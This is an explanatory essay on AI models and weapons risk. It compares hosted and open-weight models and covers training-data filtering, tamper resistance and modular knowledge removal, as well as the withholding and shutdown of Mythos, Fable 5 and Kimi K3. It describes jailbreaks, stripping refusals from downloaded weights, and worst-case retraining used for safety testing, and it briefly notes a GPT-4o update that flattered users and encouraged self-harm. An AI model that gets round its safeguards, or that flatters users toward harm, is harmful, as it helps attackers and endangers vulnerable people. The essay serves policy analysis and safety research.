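Mythos 5.1's weaknesses would hurt beginners most. The model tended to begin with an optimistic plan and reassure users about practical obstacles, then readily revise the plan when challenged. It also rarely proposed new ideas and kept returning to the same design. Reviewers found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and others that were guesses. Users who knew how to question its advice were more likely to catch these errors, while others left them uncorrected. The helpful-only version used in these tests may make such mistakes more often than the finished model.

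Better training could reduce these errors, and Anthropic is trying to reduce them because a model that makes up quantities is also less useful for research. Any safety that comes from a model's mistakes is therefore likely to be temporary.

Anthropic's own confidence has already fallen. It also judged the previous model, Mythos 5, unable to replace leading specialists, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. In February it described the catastrophic risk from its models helping with known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". By September it described the risk as "low, but still not negligible", even with safeguards in place. Both are Anthropic's assessments of its own models, and neither is quantified.

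Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because a sophisticated attacker can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. The block also keeps legitimate researchers from using the model for much useful work. Anthropic is unlikely to have accepted this if it thought the model could offer nothing beyond a textbook.

### What limits each kind of weapon

No real weapon of mass destruction is as easy to make as the one in the thought experiment, but biological weapons come closer than nuclear weapons.

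| Weapon | Main obstacle for a small group | Where a model could help most | Likely scale of one successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Getting fissile material | A group with stolen material, or a state's engineers | Much of a city |
| Chemical | Making and spreading enough of the agent | Technical problems in production | Usually one place |
| Biological | Knowledge and laboratory skill | People with some scientific training | From a few people to a pandemic |

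Living agents, unlike fissile material, can multiply, so someone building a biological weapon doesn't need a huge stock of rare material. Much of the equipment also has ordinary uses in medicine and research. Knowledge and skill are therefore a larger part of the difficulty, and a model's help removes more of it. Even if the scarcity of fissile material made an AI's nuclear instructions harmless, someone could ask it about diseases instead.

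The comparison has limits, since some biological materials are hard to get, partly because companies that make custom DNA screen their customers' orders. SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit, devised a test of whether a model can design DNA that would get past such screening and still work. Mythos 5.1 met all five of the test's criteria for one pathogen out of ten. Anthropic plans to drop the test because it doubts that a high score means a design would work in reality. But screening still gives governments and companies at least one point of control over biological weapons, which they would not have if the weapons needed only ordinary materials, as in the thought experiment.

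The larger doubt is that most of the difficulty may lie in laboratory work, which people learn through practice and from colleagues. If so, a model that writes excellent plans may change little. Some historical evidence supports this view. Terrorists have rarely used biological weapons and have killed few people with them. Even Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and science graduates, is not known to have killed anyone in its attempted biological attacks.

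But Aum's scientists had nobody to tell them what they were doing wrong, and an AI tutor might help most with correcting mistakes. Anthropic expects that a beginner would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, because making a biological weapon is long and complicated. It isn't sure, and accepts that someone might get a detailed plan in one session and then work alone. A long project would give the developer of a hosted model many more chances to notice than a single session would.

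Some people have already tried to misuse AI models in this field. Anthropic (2026) reported in September that the activity it had disrupted since December 2025 included biological misuse and work on conventional weapons. Apart from one case of illicit copying, the cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Fable and Mythos. Although the cases do not show how close anyone came to a working weapon, they mean that the share of users who would try, which Bostrom had to guess for nuclear weapons, is above zero for biological ones.

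## What changes when a model can be downloaded rather than used through its developer?

Anthropic knows about those attempts because they took place on its computers. If the same people had run a downloaded model on their own computers, the company would have had no conversations to examine or accounts to close.

### What the developer gives up

A developer can publish a filter along with the weights, and a careful business may well use it. But anyone else can switch it off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). The developer also can't check who is using the model.

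Anthropic expects that a beginner would need to ask dozens of questions to make a biological weapon, so even weak monitoring can be valuable. Suppose a developer had only a 5 per cent chance of noticing each dangerous question. If the chances were independent, it would have about an 87 per cent chance of noticing at least one of 40 questions. The real figure would probably be lower, because someone who disguises one question well will probably disguise the next one too. But if the person uses a downloaded copy, the developer can't see any of the questions.

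The developer also loses the ability to fix the model for every user. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosts, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It couldn't have done that for everyone using gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released four months later. Casper and colleagues count more than three million downloads of that model a month. A developer can publish a corrected version of an open-weight model, but people who prefer the faulty one can keep it and pass it on.

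Researchers also lose information about how a model is used once it can be downloaded. People alter open-weight models and republish them, often in other countries, so it is hard to find out who uses which version and for what. A lack of known attacks involving downloaded models is therefore weak evidence that nobody is attempting any.

People can also remove the trained refusals from a downloaded model. NPR reported that in May 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered in one popular way to stop them refusing, up from about 600 in 2024. These figures count files, not users, and many of the files are probably versions of the same few original models. Some uses are legitimate, such as security research, but someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a skyscraper.

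Some models hardly need altering to answer dangerous requests. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, in June 2026. It refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

Safeguards on hosted models also fail sometimes. NPR notes that users have gotten popular chatbots to answer forbidden questions and have used them to plan mass violence. But when a developer discovers such a failure, it can fix it for every user at once.

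### Making a model as dangerous as possible before release

Developers of open-weight models have usually reported how often a new model refuses unsafe requests, but those figures are of little use if anyone can remove the refusals. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI ran a more demanding test, described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, they trained the larger of its two versions to be as dangerous as they could make it, because an attacker with the weights could try the same thing. They assumed an attacker with expert skills and at least a million dollars for computing, who could retrain an existing model but not build an equally good one from scratch.

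They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusals fell almost to zero, and it remained about as capable as before. They then trained it further in biology, using a web browser and specialist practice material, and in cybersecurity, using 264 puzzles from hacking contests. They did not release the retrained models.

OpenAI mainly compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a hosted OpenAI model from earlier that year. It had judged o3 to be below the level it calls "High", at which a model gives beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On four biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. It beat human experts at written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, but experts were better at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On further tests run with SecureBio, the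 retrained model did about as well as o3 on average.

Wallace and colleagues also compared the retrained gpt-oss with three leading open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3. It was generally the most capable at biology, but mostly by small margins. It had a clear lead on a new test based on unpublished procedures that experts had used in their own laboratories. Even the original gpt-oss did significantly better than the other three on that test.

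The cybersecurity training made little difference. The original model had refused nothing in those tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Many of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up too soon. No version of gpt-oss did better than o3. On five simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached "High" in either area even after this training. Wallace and colleagues thought releasing the model might add a little to the biological help people could already get from downloadable models, but would not significantly advance it. Their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

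The study of gpt-oss did not test for nuclear weapons. OpenAI's safety framework tracked three kinds of severe risk at the time, and the study left out the third, AI that improves itself, because gpt-oss was far below the "High" level for that risk. OpenAI had filtered the training data for material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the study does not show how much nuclear knowledge remained or how much an attacker could have added.

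Retraining a model to cause harm is a much better test than counting refusals, and Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer reported doing it before release. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and Wallace and colleagues accept that their training material was limited and their tools were simple, so a determined attacker might have got further. They also didn't retrain the rival models, so they probably underestimated what those models could do. If so, the comparison exaggerated how much danger gpt-oss added, and the models already online were more dangerous than anyone had measured.

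That result no longer reflects the models people can download. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found that downloadable model similar overall to GPT-5.2, a hosted OpenAI model from December 2025. GPT-5.2 is much stronger than o3.

### Marginal risk and its weakness

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models to estimate its marginal risk. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, had also considered marginal risk in a 2024 report on open-weight models. The NTIA accepted that publishing weights lets more people, including malicious ones, use a model's abilities and remove its safeguards. But it asked how much risk this adds beyond that already posed by hosted models and other technology. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and not restrict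 open weights for the time being.

This reasoning is sensible when several similar models are already online, because withholding one more would deprive honest users of it and barely inconvenience an attacker.

Comparing each new model only with those already available can miss risk that builds up over many releases. If each model raised a beginner's chance of making a weapon by a tenth of its previous value, no single release would look alarming, but after 24 releases the chance would be almost ten times as high. Nobody can recall published weights, so the level of risk used for comparison can rise with each release but rarely falls. Wallace and colleagues warned about this themselves and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well. A developer could also compare its model with what was available on a fixed date, which would at least show how much the total risk had changed since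 then.

The first release of such an AI would be easy to judge because its marginal risk would be enormous. A second developer could then truthfully say that releasing an equally capable model added almost no risk. Judging by marginal risk alone therefore puts nearly all the responsibility on whoever publishes first. If models gained the ability in small steps, it might be unclear who that was.

### How long before people can download the same abilities?

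Open-weight models are now only months behind hosted ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available hosted model first reached an open-weight model's score on a common index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

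Claude Fable 5 had already reached Ergo's score in June. Less than six months after Anthropic launched that model with its block on biology questions, anyone could download a model with a similar overall score. This doesn't show that Ergo knows as much biology as Claude Fable 5. But if it does, Amazon can't impose a similar block on people who run their own copies.

Other measurements give somewhat different gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months from January to May 2026. For cybersecurity alone, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports a longer one. The British government's AI Security Institute puts the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

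The measured lag also depends on the test. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, possibly because developers can train for questions they have seen. None of these measurements is about nuclear weapons. They may also understate the lag, since companies could have stronger models that they haven't released.

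If the pattern continues, safeguards on a hosted model will keep attackers from using a new ability for perhaps three to ten months. After that, much depends on whether developers of open-weight models choose to withhold anything.

Downloading a model is easier than running it. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights, which take up more than half a terabyte even when heavily compressed, while a high-end gaming graphics card has about 32 gigabytes of memory. Most people who wanted to run Ergo at full speed would have to rent a server with data-centre chips. The rental company would know who had paid, so running Ergo this way is less private than in the thought experiment.

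But similar abilities soon fit on smaller machines. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* cites an August 2025 analysis which found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trail the best models by a year, or sometimes less. So an ability that first appears in a hosted model might be downloadable within months and run on a home computer after about a year.

Open-weight models also tend to cost less to use. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, reported in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that the best one was three points behind the leading hosted model on a common index in September, at 60 per cent of the price. Dangerous work can be cheap too. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates, at about $1,000 per attack. A little over a year earlier, gpt-oss couldn't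 get through a simple simulated network without hints, though the two tests are not comparable.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A cautious developer can host a model for a while, watch how people misuse it, and publish the weights later. This may reveal unexpected problems, but a patient attacker can wait for the download. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make the weights themselves safer.

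The most direct safeguard is to leave the dangerous material out of the model's training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this with biology in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). A program searched the training documents for listed words such as "pathogen". The stricter filter removed every document with at least two of them, about 8 per cent of the total. In a looser version, a small AI model reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model.

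O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. On the harder of two kinds of test, the filtered models did no better than chance at questions related to biological threats. They did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. They also substantially resisted being taught the missing material through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), whereas earlier protections had failed within several hundred steps.

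This would slow an attacker down but might not stop one. The retraining took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone able to do that could easily do more. They think suitable training material might be harder to get. Theirs was fairly harmless, and the collection it came from, including the tests, had cost more than $200,000 to create.

A filtered model can also use information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. The model adds little if the user could have understood the passage without help, but the danger is greater if it can explain a technical paper that the user can't follow. Adding a second kind of protection made the models much worse at using supplied passages, but no combination of protections the researchers tested held up when the model was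 both retrained and given passages.

Partial filtering may achieve very little. OpenAI roughly halved several biology-related datasets when it trained gpt-oss, yet Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well at biology as o4-mini, a similar model trained without that reduction. The *Deep Ignorance* filter was much stricter, but the models were small and weak for their time, and the tests covered only one subject. The tests also measured knowledge of facts, which is less than a model would need to help with a weapon.

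### Training a model to resist changes

A developer can also take a model that has already learned dangerous information and try to make that information hard to recover. Some methods simulate harmful retraining while the model is being trained and adjust the model so that such retraining works less well. Others disrupt how the model processes certain subjects.

The inventors of tamper-resistance methods often report that their methods withstand training on thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attacked the methods, even the best lasted only several hundred training steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. With enough data and training, people can undo the safeguards on any model, so tamper resistance can at most make this expensive. It is unclear how expensive, and Casper and colleagues think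 that even thousands of steps might take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching their models false information about biological threats, hoping this would be harder to correct than ignorance. The false information didn't improve on filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions. They suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

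### Putting dangerous knowledge in removable parts

Filtering produces one model that lacks the removed knowledge for every user, including vaccine researchers. To give those researchers a version with that knowledge, a developer would have to train a second model, which is extremely expensive at the largest sizes. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a way to get both versions from a single training run. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, most of whom work at the research company AE Studio, wrote it in collaboration with Anthropic.

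Their method adds small groups of weights, called modules, throughout the model, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a text about virology, the virology module always learns from it. The model's shared weights also help process the text, but they learn from it only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment), so most of the specialist knowledge ends up in the module. The developer can then keep the module in the version for a trusted laboratory and delete it from the version for everyone else.

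Roland and colleagues tested modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language that stood in for specialised code. Deleting a module removed the model's capability in that subject about as thoroughly as filtering would have, with little effect on its other capabilities. Each of the four modules can be kept or deleted, so one model can be set up in 16 ways. Across models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, removal was generally more effective in the larger ones.

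The modular method did better than filtering when labels were missing. In one experiment, the researchers labelled only half the training texts by subject. With filtering, the model could still predict text on the removed subject as well as a model given 85 per cent of a full ordinary training run. With the modular method, the figure was 60 per cent. Both figures are high partly because knowing English helps a model predict text on any subject. The modular method probably did better because a module that has specialised in a subject tends to absorb unlabelled texts on it too. This could be an advantage in practice, since no developer can label trillions of words perfectly.

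A developer could keep the complete model for vetted customers and publish a copy without the dangerous modules. That would preserve many of the benefits of open weights, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the method may be promising for open-weight models. But Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the results as preliminary. None of Anthropic's released models uses the method, and the company isn't sure that any ever will.

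The test of whether attackers could recover deleted knowledge was also fairly weak. It used about half a million tokens, 600 times fewer than the test in *Deep Ignorance*, and Roland and colleagues expect that a much larger effort would recover part of the deleted knowledge. They measured how well the models predicted text, so the results don't directly show how much the models could help a user. Some dangerous knowledge may also be too closely tied to useful knowledge for any method to separate them. The nuclear module was trained on ordinary research papers and Department of Energy documents, so deleting it would presumably also make the model worse at reactor safety.

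### Could a model work out what it was never taught?

All these methods remove or suppress knowledge found in the training data. A model that reasons well might rebuild some of it from what remains. Casper and colleagues note that language models can be surprisingly good at inferring general facts from hints scattered across many documents. They consider it an open question whether dangerous abilities could emerge from filtered training data.

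Filtering training data is likely to be more useful against biological weapons than nuclear ones. Much of biology consists of facts that someone had to discover in a laboratory, and a model can't easily deduce them. Physics depends more on general laws, so a model trained on ordinary physics but not on texts about weapons might be able to retrace some of the Nth Country physicists' work.

Filtering the training data would not work against the imagined AI. Nobody has ever written down a recipe for a nuclear weapon made from ordinary materials, so there is no document to remove. The AI would work out the recipe from general science. To prevent that, a developer would have to remove the science, and the model could then no longer help develop the medicines and better materials that were the reason for publishing it.

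## Have capable models been withheld, and what came of it?

A developer that can't make a model's weights safe to publish can still keep the model to itself or limit it to selected users. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 for most of 2019. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and two months later the American government made the company cut off access to two newer models that people were already using. The fears in these cases were about fake news and hacking, not nuclear weapons, but the cases still help show what withholding a model can achieve.

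### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs after being trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. In the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI gave "concerns about malicious applications" as its reason for not releasing the trained model, and it published a much smaller version instead. One fear was that people would use the full model to generate fake news stories, as Synced (2019) recalled when OpenAI finally released it.

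OpenAI's full GPT-2 model had about 1.5 billion weights, and the first public version had 124 million. In May 2019, OpenAI adopted what it called a staged release, in which it published increasingly large versions and looked for misuse before publishing the next. In August it published a version with 774 million weights, about half the full number, and said that misuse of this version could still change its plan to publish the whole model. Staging suits open weights because a developer that finds misuse can withhold the larger versions, even though it can't take back those it has already published.

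Meanwhile, OpenAI let selected research institutions study the full model. Their work confirmed that its text could seem as credible as *New York Times* articles and was very hard to detect, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. OpenAI found no malicious use of the versions it had published. It also knew of five other groups that had reproduced the full model, so withholding it was no longer much of a barrier. Some of those groups also chose a staged release, which suggests that OpenAI's example had some influence.

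OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model on 5 November, nearly nine months after announcing it. By then OpenAI had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing, but had seen no strong evidence that anyone had done so. It acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat.

In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls GPT-2 harmless and says the fear of it sounds funny in hindsight, but he thinks it was highly reasonable at the time because OpenAI didn't know what it had. The public probably lost little from the delayed release, since the weakness that made GPT-2 harmless also limited its usefulness. But a false alarm can make people take the next warning less seriously. GPT-2's harmlessness is poor evidence about stronger models, and OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as generated text became more reliable.

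### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had much better evidence of danger when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview. In the company's tests, the model found and exploited "zero-day" flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The software's makers don't know about these flaws, so no fix exists when an attacker first uses one. Depending on the flaw, the attacker might crash a machine, steal data or take complete control. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a system card of more than 240 pages for the model, its first for a model that the public couldn't use.

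Anthropic's safety policy didn't require it to withhold the model from general release. A footnote in the system card says the decision did not stem from the policy, whose main concerns included chemical and biological weapons, AI with the wrong aims, and AI that speeds up AI research. Mowshowitz thought it should alarm people that the policy had missed the danger, though he was somewhat reassured that Anthropic withheld the model anyway. A company that followed only its written thresholds could release a model whose most dangerous ability those thresholds didn't cover.

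Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, under terms that restricted them to cybersecurity work. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners include Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and the company promised up to $100 million in free use. This was meant to let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. Early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. Automated tests had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching the flaw.

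By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

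Repairs were much slower outside companies like these. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers. By 22 May it had reported 1,596 flaws to them and knew of fixes for 97, according to company figures relayed in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By 2 November it had reported 5,087 and knew of fixes for 629 (Anthropic, 2026). The share with a known fix had doubled, from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number without one had tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

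Anthropic had expected more fixes to arrive as time passed, and it may not hear about all of them. But it acknowledged that it was adding to the work of people who were already overloaded. Some maintainers asked it to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws by November, and outside experts had confirmed 1,862 of them before it sent them. It sent the other 3,225 without that check, sometimes because maintainers had asked for unchecked findings, so some may be false alarms. The checking is slow, and by then the outside experts had examined fewer than 6,400 of the nearly 38,000 possible flaws that Anthropic's models had flagged.

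Security specialists have questioned the project's figures. Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, welcomed the discoveries but found something "fishy" about the data, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that among flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had assessed, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixed flaws when its detailed ledger showed 202.

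Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, but his comparison uses Anthropic's own published records, and he considers AI tools extremely valuable for finding flaws. The project seems to have made some important software safer, though by much less than a count of 10,000 serious flaws would suggest, because a discovery doesn't help defenders until someone has repaired the flaw and users have installed the repair.

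They also had less time than Anthropic expected. On 2 June, the company's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other developers would have models of this class within six to twelve months, but OpenAI was already close. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, by the British testers at AISI, reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in six of ten attempts, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten. Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation that no model had solved before.

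By 13 May, about five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI's model was generally available, as Schneier noted in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*. OpenAI hosts GPT-5.5, so it could still refuse requests and watch for misuse, but withholding Mythos Preview no longer kept this level of ability from the public. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI increasingly sees hacking ability as a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently. If so, developers will continue to develop it without trying to.

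Limited access also meant that Anthropic chose which defenders got a head start. In June it invited about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would eventually need the most advanced tools. In October it opened a wider programme that security professionals can apply to join, with three levels of access. Admitting more people helps protect more software but makes it harder to be sure that none of them is an attacker.

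### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a stronger model to the public as Claude Fable 5 and to trusted Glasswing partners as Claude Mythos 5. It made Fable's filters against hacking strict enough to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that an attacker who got slightly past them would still not reach anything dangerous.

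People soon found ways past Fable 5's safeguards. Xander Davies of AISI wrote that his team developed a "jailbreak", a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards, within a few hours of getting access. After two more days, the team could sometimes make the model carry out several steps of a malicious task. Researchers at Amazon separately got it to identify software flaws. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally warned the Treasury secretary and other officials. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that the government then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix or withdraw Fable 5, and that Amodei declined.

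On 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive, issued under export controls, to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company couldn't reliably check anyone's nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. The directive cited national security without giving details. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the reason was a jailbreak that essentially involved asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws.

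Anthropic argued that this added almost no risk. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same flaws Amazon had described. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. Judged by marginal risk, then, the technique gave little reason to single out Fable 5.

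Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion, but anyone with access to those models could check it. A better argument for the government is that one successful jailbreak may be a sign of others. AISI's progress supports this a little, though nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic accepts that it is probably impossible to make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. If any jailbreak were enough reason to withdraw a model, no developer could keep a hosted model available for long.

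### Conditions for return, and the critics

On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, set out the conditions. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option to reimpose the controls.

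Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The proposed scale is based on how much the jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it leaves for the attacker, and how easy it is to find. Such a scale might have helped in June, when the company and the government disagreed about whether a minor jailbreak justified a shutdown.

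*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) collects much of the criticism of the order. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the Trump administration, couldn't tell whether it was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security, and called it "cartoonish" either way. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, expected it to drive Chinese-born researchers back to China. The security researcher Peter Girnus blamed Anthropic, which had spent months emphasising how dangerous its models were. He argued that if a company keeps describing its product as a weapon, a government will eventually believe it.

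European politicians objected to depending on a service that the US government could turn off. Tom Tugendhat, a British member of Parliament, complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight. Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process based on law and technical evidence.

The government's order also hindered one of its likely aims, protecting against hackers, because it took Mythos 5 away from the people using it to find and repair flaws. American defenders got it back after two weeks, but on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating to restore access for its foreign partners.

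The government took a less disruptive approach to OpenAI's next model, intervening before people had come to rely on it. In late June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request and delayed the full public launch. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal". Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an order setting up a voluntary scheme for developers to let officials examine their most advanced models before release.

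### Kimi K3

On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, at first only as a hosted model. It promised to publish the weights on 27 July, as Axios reported in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Demand was so high that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions within days, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. After the weights were published, other companies could run the model on their own computers, which relieves that kind of shortage.

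AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 before the weights came out. They found it clearly weaker at hacking than the best American models, in a joint assessment that CAISI (2026) published on 23 July. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, while the best American models reached between 28 and 29. In another test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. The best models gained full control in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

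But Kimi K3 completed all of "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying to attack systems. CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it a way in. The simulation had no defenders watching for intruders, so real networks would often be harder to attack. Still, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete this attack. Less than four months after Anthropic announced it, anyone could download a model that sometimes did the same.

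Moonshot published the weights as planned, under a licence that lets people use, alter and pass on the model, according to TechInformed. With 2.8 trillion weights, Kimi K3 is about 1,800 times the size of GPT-2, so most people who wanted to run it, including criminals, would have to rent the hardware. Until 27 July, Moonshot could have delayed the release in response to the tests, or the Chinese government could have ordered a delay. After that, neither could recall copies that people had downloaded.

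If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5 on 9 June, people in many countries would have had copies by the time the directive arrived three days later. The government could have tried to stop further downloads from American sites, but it could not have stopped people from using the copies they already had. The 18-day shutdown was clumsy and may have been unnecessary, but it was possible only because Anthropic hosted the model. It was also easy to reverse once the government changed its mind.

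American restrictions did nothing to delay Kimi K3's release. In the summer of 2026, the government shut off a hosted model with unusually strong safeguards because of a jailbreak that revealed little. A month later, Kimi K3, a weaker model with ineffective safeguards, was free to download. Restricting Fable's hacking abilities could still have been useful, since they were well beyond Kimi K3's. But such a restriction can be useful only for a limited time unless developers in other countries hold back too.

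### What defenders could do with the time

The value of a delay depends mainly on what people can fix before it ends. Delay is unusually useful for software because a programmer can often repair a flaw in days or weeks, and each repair protects every user who installs it, whatever model an attacker later gets. Mozilla made good use of its early access because it employed people who could fix what the model found, but the same access was less useful to a volunteer with hundreds of reports to read. Funding more maintainers might therefore have helped more than extending the delay by a few weeks.

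Even in software, the advantage is temporary. A published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and GLM-5.3 has turned Firefox patches into attacks before users had updated. New code introduces new flaws, and a stronger model may find old ones that Mythos Preview missed.

On the day the government lifted its controls, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the abilities of the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons. The comparison may fairly convey how much the models matter to national security, but it is a misleading guide to handling them. If Mythos Preview had explained how to make a nuclear weapon from ordinary materials, the 50 partners could not have protected cities by updating software.

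Giving the imagined AI to 200 carefully chosen organisations would also be reckless, because many thousands of employees might then be able to ask it how to build a bomb. If one of them leaked the design, nobody could quickly issue a fix, as a software maker can when a flaw in its product leaks. A developer might still let a very small group use such an AI, but it couldn't plan on a wider release a few weeks later, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

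## Would the law already forbid releasing such a model?

The American government could probably use existing law to stop the release of such a model if it learned what the model could do before anyone published it. The most relevant law is the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which lets the government ask a court to block a disclosure about nuclear weapons in advance. But no court is known to have applied the Act to an AI model. Newer American laws on AI mostly require developers to disclose risks, not to withhold anything.

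### Secret from birth

Most government secrets are secret because an official classified them. Under the Atomic Energy Act, however, data in a category called Restricted Data is secret unless officials have released it. The category covers "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (essentially plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy (definition quoted by Warren, 1979, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*). The U.S. Code requires officials to keep reviewing the category and to release whatever they can "without undue risk to the common defense and security".

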